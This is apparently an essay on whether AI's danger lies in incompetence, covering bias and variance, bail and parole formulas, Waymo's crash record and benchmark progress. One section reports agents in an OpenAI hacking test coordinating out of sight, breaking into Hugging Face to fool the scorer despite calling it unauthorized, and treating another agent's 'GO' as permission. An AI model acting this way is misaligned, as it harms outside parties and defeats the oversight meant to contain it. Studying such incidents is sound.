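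Error-incoherence is also a proportion, the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 50 to 5 and variance from 50 to 15, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%. And a consistent error need not come from a goal. A model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle has a large bias, but the cause is probably just a factual mistake.

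### The Hugging Face breach

A security breach in July 2026 is much harder to classify. OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software and had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for the public. Each agent, a copy of a model that could run programs and act over many steps, had to retrieve a hidden code from a target program by exploiting a specific flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

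METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and some 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. They broke into the company's servers and, by OpenAI's account, obtained a limited amount of private data.

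Many of the agents were given an impossible problem. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods as they spent more effort.

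The attack was pointless. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes without breaking into the target programs. But they had read a published description of the test and concluded that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the codes. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they already had.

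METR found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, so by the test of knowledge they did not misunderstand what people wanted. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then decided that the goal mattered more. A few refused, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours beforehand quickly joined in.

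Capability made things worse. The agents combined several previously unknown security flaws, and less capable agents would probably have failed the test and harmed no one. Domingos's remedy of smarter machines therefore looks unhelpful here, at least if "smarter" means better at breaking into computers. But capability was not the only factor. In a later test, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and surrounding software it uses for the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. These additions changed the models' behavior without making them less capable.

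The agents' errors were both consistent and scattered. Hundreds of agents worked together for days to fool the scorer, and one coordinated much of the work. But they also overwrote each other's files and crashed their own machines. Some even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which is odd if they were only pursuing a high score. They were also gullible. One agent wrote that it should not harm systems outside the test and paused, but when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as authorisation.

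This account may not be fully reliable. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They caught the model making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. But the evidence for the main events doesn't depend on the model's analysis, since OpenAI and Hugging Face both disclosed the breach.

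The breach is awkward for Pinker because it happened during the kind of testing he expects sensible engineers to do. It also doesn't fit the paper-clip story he criticises, since the agents understood the limits of their task and their worst mistake was about the scorer. OpenAI also made mistakes. One of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI thinks its monitoring software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but it was not running the software on these tests.

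Premise 2 of the incompetence argument fits the case badly, because the agents attacked another company without anyone giving them the authority to. A defender could count staying within a job's limits as part of competence, which would make the agents incompetent by definition. But a superintelligence that pursued the wrong goal would then be incompetent too, and premise 4 would no longer compare two different dangers. Premise 1 can cover the agents' false belief about the scorer and their trust in one another's orders. Their willingness to break rules they understood is better treated as a separate problem, which greater capability may not solve.

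## The comparison with human decision-makers

People often respond to lists of machine errors by saying that humans make errors too. If a hospital stops using a flawed diagnostic program, doctors still have to diagnose the patients, and they will get some diagnoses wrong. On this objection, a machine's errors count against it only if the people it replaces make fewer or less harmful errors. Dennett conceded this point about diagnostic machines that were provably better than doctors.

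Richard Thaler went further in his 2015 essay for Edge, writing that people's refusal to use better statistical models disturbed him more than the prospect of a machine takeover. His main example was hiring. Recruiters at his business school spent many hours interviewing students, although researchers had known for more than four decades that interviews barely predict who will do a job well. A model based on measures such as relevant grades did better, but each recruiter believed that his own interviews were the exception. Thaler thought football coaches were just as stubborn. The economist David Romer found in 2006 that American football teams kicked the ball away far too often instead of using their last attempt to advance. Thaler wrote that they were still kicking as often nine years later.

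Thaler admitted that he had no basis for judging whether thinking machines would be dangerous, so his essay offers little evidence about premise 4. But it does challenge premise 3, because a machine that errs may still do less harm than the person who would otherwise decide.

### Formulas and experts

The research Thaler relied on goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Meehl asked whether a specialist's judgment or a formula based on past cases better predicts outcomes such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess chose 21 facts about each Illinois prisoner, such as whether he had ever held a job, and gave him a point for each one in his favour. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16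 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

Burgess then used the records of 1,000 men to compare his method with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. He counted anyone with ten points or more as a good risk.

| | Correct about men expected to keep parole | Correct about men expected to violate it |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
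| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

The points did at least as well as either psychiatrist, even though the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" and the points had to classify everyone. But about half the men classified as likely violators did not violate parole. A parole board could accept that Burgess's method had beaten the psychiatrists and still think it too inaccurate to justify keeping someone in prison.

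Meehl reviewed 20 studies, and the psychologist Robyn Dawes later gathered many more, according to Dietvorst and colleagues. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes argued that a formula doesn't need carefully chosen weights. Simply adding up the right factors, as Burgess had done, often beat the experts. Dawes thought people were good at knowing which facts matter but bad at combining them consistently. Experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people quickly abandon a model after seeing it err.

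Recht also summarises two later reviews. Grove and colleagues (2000) examined 136 predictions. The formula was more accurate by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were close in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. In a 2006 review of 48 predictions, Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that the formula did better in 52%, the two were about equal in 38%, and the experts did better in 10%.

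Recht thinks the formula wins almost by definition. Meehl's contests had a short list of possible outcomes, gave both sides the same data, and scored them on their average performance. Suppose that 70% of prisoners with a certain record stay out of trouble. A formula that predicts good behaviour for all of them will be right 70% of the time. A psychiatrist who knows only the record cannot do better on average. If he calls 70% of them safe and 30% dangerous, with nothing to tell them apart, he will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

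A clinician can beat a statistical formula only if he notices something relevant that the record leaves out. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. A study that gives the clinician and the formula the same data leaves the clinician little chance to notice such facts, so it is weaker evidence about a real clinic, where the doctor can look at the patient.

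The formula also depends on future cases resembling past ones. Meehl's literature is therefore good evidence for using a machine on cases like those in the past, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan were worried about what happens when the cases are different.

### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and three colleagues later produced some of the best-known evidence in favor of machines in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City. Judges there decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based mainly on whether they expect him to return to court. The researchers trained a program to predict this from several hundred thousand past cases. In a simulation, the program jailed as many defendants as the judges had but cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7%. It could instead jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase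 in missed appearances.

These figures are hard to verify because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose a man with a harmless-looking record says in court that he plans to flee, and the judge jails him for it. The program uses only his record and would release him, and the data can't show that this would be a mistake because he had no chance to miss a court date. If the researchers assume he would have behaved like released men with similar records, they make the program look better than it is.

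The researchers dealt with this by comparing lenient and strict judges who see similar defendants. If a lenient judge releases 90 people out of 100 and a strict one releases 80, the program can choose ten more to jail from the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour is on record. The researchers can then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. The program did better in such comparisons. But they cannot test it on people whom even the lenient judge jailed, and the headline figures depend on estimates for those people. A simulation also cannot show how judges would use the program in court.

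Factors other than accuracy at predicting missed appearances may also matter. A judge might release someone who is slightly more likely to miss court because that person would lose their job if jailed. In an interview published by Chicago Booth, Mullainathan also argued that people are right to worry about biased data in criminal justice, but that human decision-makers add their own biases to those in the data. He thinks algorithms could remove the most bias in the same areas where people worry most about biased algorithms.

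### Waymo's crash record

Driving is easier to compare because a crash is usually visible whoever was at the wheel. The death in Tempe could not show whether self-driving cars were more dangerous than human drivers, but Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven far enough for a serious comparison. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compares 127 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver, up to September 2025, with human driving in the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars drive more often in dense areas and late at night, when crashes are more common, so the researchers weighted the human figures to match.

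| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with the matched benchmark | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

The weighting raised the human crash rates by a factor of between 1.41 and 1.71. Even without it, Waymo's rate of injury crashes would be roughly 70% to 75% lower than the human rate. Awan (2026) reports in *Waymo research*, a reprint of a company post, that the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted the study after peer review. More recent figures from Waymo, covering 271.3 million miles through June 2026, also show 82% fewer injury crashes.

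Waymo's own researchers wrote that study, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did one for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Rise of the machines*, which they published before any journal had reviewed it. From 2021 to 2024, the period they studied, companies had to report even trivial bumps by driverless cars, while people left many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have told the police about. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

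The results varied between cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a rate 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. The San Francisco figure may be unfair to Waymo, because its cars drove mostly in the city itself, while the human benchmark included Oakland and other surrounding areas.

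Some of the human drivers in these benchmarks were drunk or distracted. Including them is reasonable for deciding whether robotaxis make a city's roads safer, but as Teoh and colleagues point out, the comparison doesn't show that robotaxis drive better than a sober, attentive person could. About half of the Waymo cars in their crash sample were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Better brakes and warning systems in newer cars seem to explain little of Waymo's advantage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest models.

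Deaths are still too rare to compare. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the 36,560 road deaths in 2018 come to roughly one for every 90 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average one or two deaths in 127 million miles, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would be weak evidence of safer driving.

### Errors that every copy shares

An average error rate also doesn't show how errors are distributed. Suppose that different people make 1,000 decisions independently and get 5% of them wrong. They will make about 50 errors, and rarely more than 70. A single model makes the same decisions almost perfectly, but has a 3% chance of a fault that makes all 1,000 wrong. The model has the lower average, about 30 errors, even though it can get every decision wrong at once.

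If every error does the same harm, the model is still the better choice. But if the office can correct up to 100 errors in each batch before they do any harm, it will almost always have time to correct the people's errors. When the model fails, 900 errors will get through, or 27 harmful errors a batch when averaged over all batches. A short trial would probably miss this fault, as it would the lender's rare $2 million errors.

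NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes a fault of this kind. Waymo had designed its cars not to get in the way of buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while its lights were still flashing. All 3,067 cars had the fault. Waymo knew of no collisions but counted 12 traffic citations, and it updated every car between November 5 and 17. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district counted five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

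Waymo's total mileage is less reassuring about such faults than it looks, because it combines many versions of the software. A new release can introduce an error that none of the previous miles could have revealed, whereas a human driver with ten safe years behind her will drive much the same way tomorrow.

Cars can also fail together when the software works as designed. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes sent the company requests to confirm that it was safe to go. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the cars handled 7,000 dark signals, but some froze and caused traffic jams. According to Smart Cities Dive, the requests came faster than Waymo could answer them. Human staff who can handle occasional requests may be unable to keep up when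 the whole fleet sends them at once.

People's errors are not always independent either. Romer's coaches nearly all made the same mistake, and so did Thaler's recruiters, for years after researchers had pointed it out. Once a company finds a shared software error, though, it can correct it much faster than anyone could retrain thousands of drivers. On April 20, 2026, a Waymo car without passengers slowed down for floodwater but drove into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded that same day by restricting where and when all 3,791 of its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent fix.

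### Strange errors and lost responsibility

Machines may make fewer errors than people, but they make errors that nobody is prepared for. A child crossing in front of a school bus may know to watch for a driver who fails to stop, but she is less likely to expect a car that stops and then starts again. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give another example in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. A program decided whether ill people qualified for a caregiver, and its assessment included a question about foot problems. An assessor recorded that one person had none because the person was an amputee. A human official who met the applicant would have understood at once that the answer was misleading.

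Strange errors don't seem to have cancelled out Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, divided crashes over 56.7 million miles into 11 types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers. At intersections, its rate of injury crashes with other vehicles was 96% lower. But researchers took these categories from records of human crashes, so an unfamiliar kind of failure might not be noticeable in them.

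It can also be harder to hold anyone responsible for a machine's error. Barocas and colleagues warn that when software makes a decision, it can seem that nobody made it. They mention the British Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over about 20 years because of flawed accounting software. Better average accuracy would not have helped a postmaster who could not persuade anyone that the software was wrong about her. But this problem depends heavily on the law. In the humanities grants case, McMahon refused to let the government blame ChatGPT, and US rules require Waymo to report defects to a regulator.

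### A person or a bureaucracy

Barocas and colleagues reject the comparison with a lone human for many important decisions, because employers, lenders and universities rarely let one person decide freely. These institutions have rules, several people with different roles, and often a way to appeal, partly because individuals are inconsistent and biased. Barocas and colleagues also answer a possible defence of machines, that people cannot explain their decisions either. Following the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, they say this is why institutions require people to give reasons.

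Suppose caseworkers wrongly decide 10% of benefit claims and appeals correct 70% of those errors, leaving a final error rate of 3%. A program that wrongly decides only 6% of claims is more accurate than the caseworkers, but if the office abolishes appeals when it installs the program, the final error rate doubles to 6%. If the office keeps appeals, and they correct the same share of errors, the same program lowers the final rate to 1.8%.

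Bureaucracies can also be bad at achieving their own goals. Barocas and colleagues discuss a study by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, who found that US housing authorities gave veterans priority over households that were struggling more with rent, and seldom explained why. To train a program, officials would have to say what they wanted it to predict, and the public could then argue with their choice. Automation also makes decisions more consistent, although consistent decisions can still be based on irrelevant criteria.

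### When the objection succeeds

The objection that people also make mistakes succeeds when tests on the same job show that the machine does less harm on average than the people it would replace, the job stays like the one tested, and no single fault could cause enough damage to outweigh that advantage. Premise 3 then gives no reason to keep the machine out of that job.

A comparison between an AI and a human decision-maker has to measure how well each achieves the purpose of the job. Barocas and colleagues describe a program that a healthcare system used to choose patients for extra care. The program used predicted medical costs as a proxy for need. Black patients tended to have lower costs than other patients who were equally ill, so it underestimated how much they would benefit. Even if it had predicted costs better than any doctor, it would still have chosen the wrong patients.

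Waymo comes closest to meeting these conditions, at least on ordinary streets in cities with little snow. Its record there may not hold in new places. According to NHTSA (2026), after Waymo's cars began driving on freeways, the company restricted freeway trips because of problems around construction zones. It began to resume them on June 25, 2026, after a software update. The danger from shared faults also grows with the fleet. A fault in 3,000 taxis can block streets in a few cities, but the same fault in most of a country's cars could stop ambulances across the country.

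The grant cancellations fail almost every test. Nobody measured ChatGPT's accuracy, and the alternative was to use the ratings NEH staff had already made by hand. A sepsis alert does not replace anyone, so the fair comparison is between doctors who receive it and doctors who don't. A chatbot can do thousands of jobs, and it may be better than people at one and much worse at another. Waymo's record is a good reason to let Waymo drive in Phoenix, but it is not evidence that a chatbot should decide who gets a grant.

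## Whether rising capabilities have outdated the argument

AI has improved very quickly, and critics of the incompetence argument think this defeats premise 1, the claim that deployed AI systems are incompetent in ways that are hard to see. A comparison between a machine and the people it would replace goes out of date when the machine improves. Bundy and others made the argument when the most famous AI systems could only play Go or chess. They and later writers supported it with examples of things machines could not do, and machines have since learned to do many of them. The critics think people who have been wrong about one example after another should expect their current examples to go out of date too.

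### Four failures that machines overcame

In 2019, Mind Matters used Winograd's pronoun puzzles to argue that computers were too stupid to make decisions, but the example was outdated by the end of that year. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how programs improved at these puzzles. Guessing gets half of them right, and no program did much better at a contest in 2016. By 2018 one system had reached 57.1%, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Another reached 72.5% in May 2019, and by that November the best score was 90.1%.

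Arithmetic took longer. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it reported that the model got fewer than 10% of five-digit additions right. By July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) was claiming that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Many current products can also do a sum by writing a short program, so it matters less whether the model can do it unaided.

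In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. About a year later, GPT-4 could answer questions of this kind. Controlling a robot is still much harder than answering questions about objects. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on Ember-0, a robotics benchmark, in November 2026. The previous best was 20%.

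The researcher François Chollet published a set of abstraction puzzles in 2019, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. GPT-3 solved none. OpenAI's o3 reached about 76% in December 2024, and GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 98.5%.

This list is selective, as lists of automation disasters also are. Critics of AI also complained that language models make up facts, and most models still do so often. But the four examples are enough to show that what machines can't do now is a poor basis for a lasting argument.

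### The record in late 2026

Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, has twice replaced its puzzles as machines got better at solving them. ARC-AGI-2 has harder grids. *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* reports that the best entry in a 2025 contest solved 24% of a hidden set at $0.20 per puzzle. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8% at $0.50 per puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports. Later scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game:

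| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work.

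The harness affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than how long the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning switched off, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. It also notes that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

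Anyone who cited the low scores of spring 2026 as proof of stupidity was therefore partly wrong even then. OpenAI found that preserving Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its score. With these changes, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness (the software around the model). But institutions buy or build the harness as well as the model, and a good model in a poor harness can make a poor system.

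Before it launched ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected machines to need many more moves than people even when they won. But with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still does not consider the model artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

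FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics test by the research group Epoch AI. QbitAI, a Chinese technology site, reported a best score of about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch published a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors may explain some of the AI systems' earlier failures.

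### How long a task AI can do

METR's time horizons come closer to measuring practical work, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it estimates them. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the human time. The curve can be written as

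chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. To get 80%, (t/h)ᵏ has to equal 1/4. Suppose that h is 16 hours and k is 0.5. Then t is one-sixteenth of h, or one hour:

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
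| 80% | 1 hour |
| 90% | 12 minutes |
| 99% | 6 seconds |

These numbers are realistic. In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizons at about 14.5 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%, though it later corrected a mistake in its method. The six-second figure is only what the formula implies. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

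The 80% horizon is so much shorter because a task's difficulty depends on more than its length. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model reaches an 80% success rate only at shorter lengths, where it fails few tasks of any kind.

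GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about four minutes. By spring 2026, the figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019.

METR could not say how far above 16 hours Mythos's time horizon was. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. If a model succeeds at nearly every task in the set, its time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, is longer than the longest tasks, and METR has to guess how much longer. Cheating adds to the uncertainty, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

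Two outside analyses suggest that the growth is real but the exact horizons are not very precise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in those estimates could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early growth less impressive, but not the growth since early 2025, when the best models had already passed 30 minutes.

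METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026. In their title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe AI capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), growth on some kinds of task is still exponential, but models did worse where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

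### What the tests leave out

Defenders of premise 1 have long replied that a machine can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, who was writing many of the pronoun puzzles, that engineers would find "clever tricks" to solve the puzzles without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and his *Rebooting AI* co-author Gary Marcus, say Hofstadter was right and no longer accept success on the puzzles as evidence of common sense.

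This may be true, but Davis and Marcus helped to design or promote the test, and critics can fairly complain that the two rejected it only after machines had passed. Passing a test should count at least somewhat in machines' favour if failing it counts against them.

A model might also do well because its training data contained the answers, which is a reasonable suspicion about old puzzles published online. This is a weaker explanation for results on ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize does not publish the games it uses for official scores, although a developer can still train a model on similar games.

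The more serious problem is that tests are more clearly defined than most real work. As Persuasion points out, lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly a definite right answer, and METR accepts that most jobs don't. METR also rated how messy each task was in its original 2025 study, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are now old, but the November results suggest that open-ended work is still a weakness.

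In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He argues that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks imply, and that the difference is growing. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's trend would predict. This is some of the best evidence against treating horizons as a measure of ability at work. But Naam is disputing the forecast that superintelligence will arrive soon, and he calls the real capabilities impressive. The internal figures could also understate the improvement if employees give better models harder and messier jobs.

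There is some evidence that AI is useful in real research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation, concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. However, the 1.9 comes from benchmark scores, so it won't persuade someone who distrusts benchmarks. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

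Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". He writes that it solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. His evidence is mostly his own experience and comments from other users, who disagree with each other. Nobody who tried it at the media company Every switched to it, while one user said it had finished a mathematics project that they had spent two months on with another model. A system with this mix of abilities is not stupid in any ordinary sense, but it could still be a bad choice to run an office because it misjudges what people want.

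Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, one of the two linguists behind the octopus thought experiment, are more dismissive. In *「超知能」近づく？* (2026), they argue that the summer's hacking incidents were really security failures, and that AI's mathematical results were less novel than they looked. Poor security did make the attack on Hugging Face easier, but the agents still had to find several previously unknown flaws. And solving hard problems takes competence even when the methods are known.

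### Old systems and new authority

Even if the best systems were excellent, many institutions would be using something worse. In OpenAI's tests of its own models on everyday tasks such as shopping and meal planning, GPT-6 Astra scored 80%, while GPT-5.2, which is nine months older, scored 49.3%, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. Many healthcare organizations kept using Epic's original sepsis model for years after the company released a better one.

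This reply may get weaker, because good models are getting cheaper. ARC Prize spent about $19,000 to get 99.9% from GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Two months later, the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.2% for $1,500. But price was never the only obstacle, since someone at the hospital also has to notice that a better system exists, test it and install it.

A stronger reply is that people give machines more authority as the machines improve, so the gap between authority and competence need not close. METR's curve shows how this could happen. In the formula, success depends only on how long a task is relative to the horizon. Suppose again that k is 0.5. One manager keeps giving the machine one-hour jobs as it improves, while another always gives it jobs as long as its current horizon:

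| 50% horizon | Success on one-hour jobs | Success on jobs as long as the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 80% | 50% |
| 256 hours | 94% | 50% |

The second manager's machine has become 256 times as capable by this measure and still fails half the time. Each failure also matters more, because it wastes a longer job and whoever checks the work has more to read.

Managers have reasons to behave like this. A company that hands more work to AI may be able to undercut its competitors, and a run of successes makes the next job look safe. Live Science predicts that companies will dismiss workers long before AI has proved that it can replace them, because executives mistake fluent language for dependable work. Those companies would lose the people who knew enough to catch the errors. Human researchers still control the work at Anthropic, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous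 contributions would soon play a larger role.

But nobody has shown that the authority people give machines always grows as fast as the machines' competence. People can take authority away from a machine, as Waymo did when it restricted its cars' freeway trips. They also tend to abandon an algorithm after they see it make mistakes. Authority is most likely to exceed competence where mistakes are hard to notice or do little harm to the person delegating.

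Critics can answer that a gap measured against ever harder tasks doesn't show incompetence. Most employers would not call someone stupid for finishing only half of all two-day programming jobs in unfamiliar code. Some of the people METR paid also failed at its tasks, and ErnestScribbler calculates that accounting for those failures would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

This answer shows that "stupid" is the wrong word, but it doesn't refute the claim that people give systems authority the systems aren't competent to use, because competence depends on the job. The surgeon would be incompetent at an operation beyond her skill, however good she was at others. But every system is incompetent at something, so the claim matters only for jobs that people have actually handed over.

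### Which version of premise 1 survives

Some versions of premise 1 are now false, such as the claims that leading AI systems are limited to one narrow skill or can't handle pronouns, sums or unfamiliar puzzles. Random Lengths News calls AI "not intelligent at all", which is false if it refers to what these systems can do. If it means that they lack understanding, the test results don't settle whether it is true.

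The more modest version of the argument, that deployed systems get some cases wrong and people cannot easily tell which, still holds. Old and cheap systems have this problem today, and the newest models still seem weak at work that requires judgment. High scores may make the problem worse, because a manager who hears that a model has beaten every mathematics test will probably not suspect that it is bad at designing tests of AI.

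It is too early to test the claim that AI will remain incompetent at long, open-ended work. METR has only just begun to measure such work, and people often disagree about whether it was done well. It is also too early to test whether institutions will keep giving AI more authority than it can competently handle. That would take records of which decisions institutions give to machines and how those decisions turn out, and in the Veterans Affairs contracts case even the department's employees could not see who had made the final decisions.

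## From "stupid" to "unpredictably unreliable"

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Slate published an article warning that chatbots would end up killing people if they handled medical questions or staffed suicide hotlines, because they were "far too stupid" for that much power. The article described a chatbot as a fancier version of a phone's autocomplete. It compared people who believed in machine intelligence to the audiences of a famous chess-playing "robot" from 1770 that had a human player hidden inside. Within six months, GPT-4 was passing professional exams. The warning about hotlines was still sensible, but these results gave readers who had expected autocomplete a reason to ignore it.

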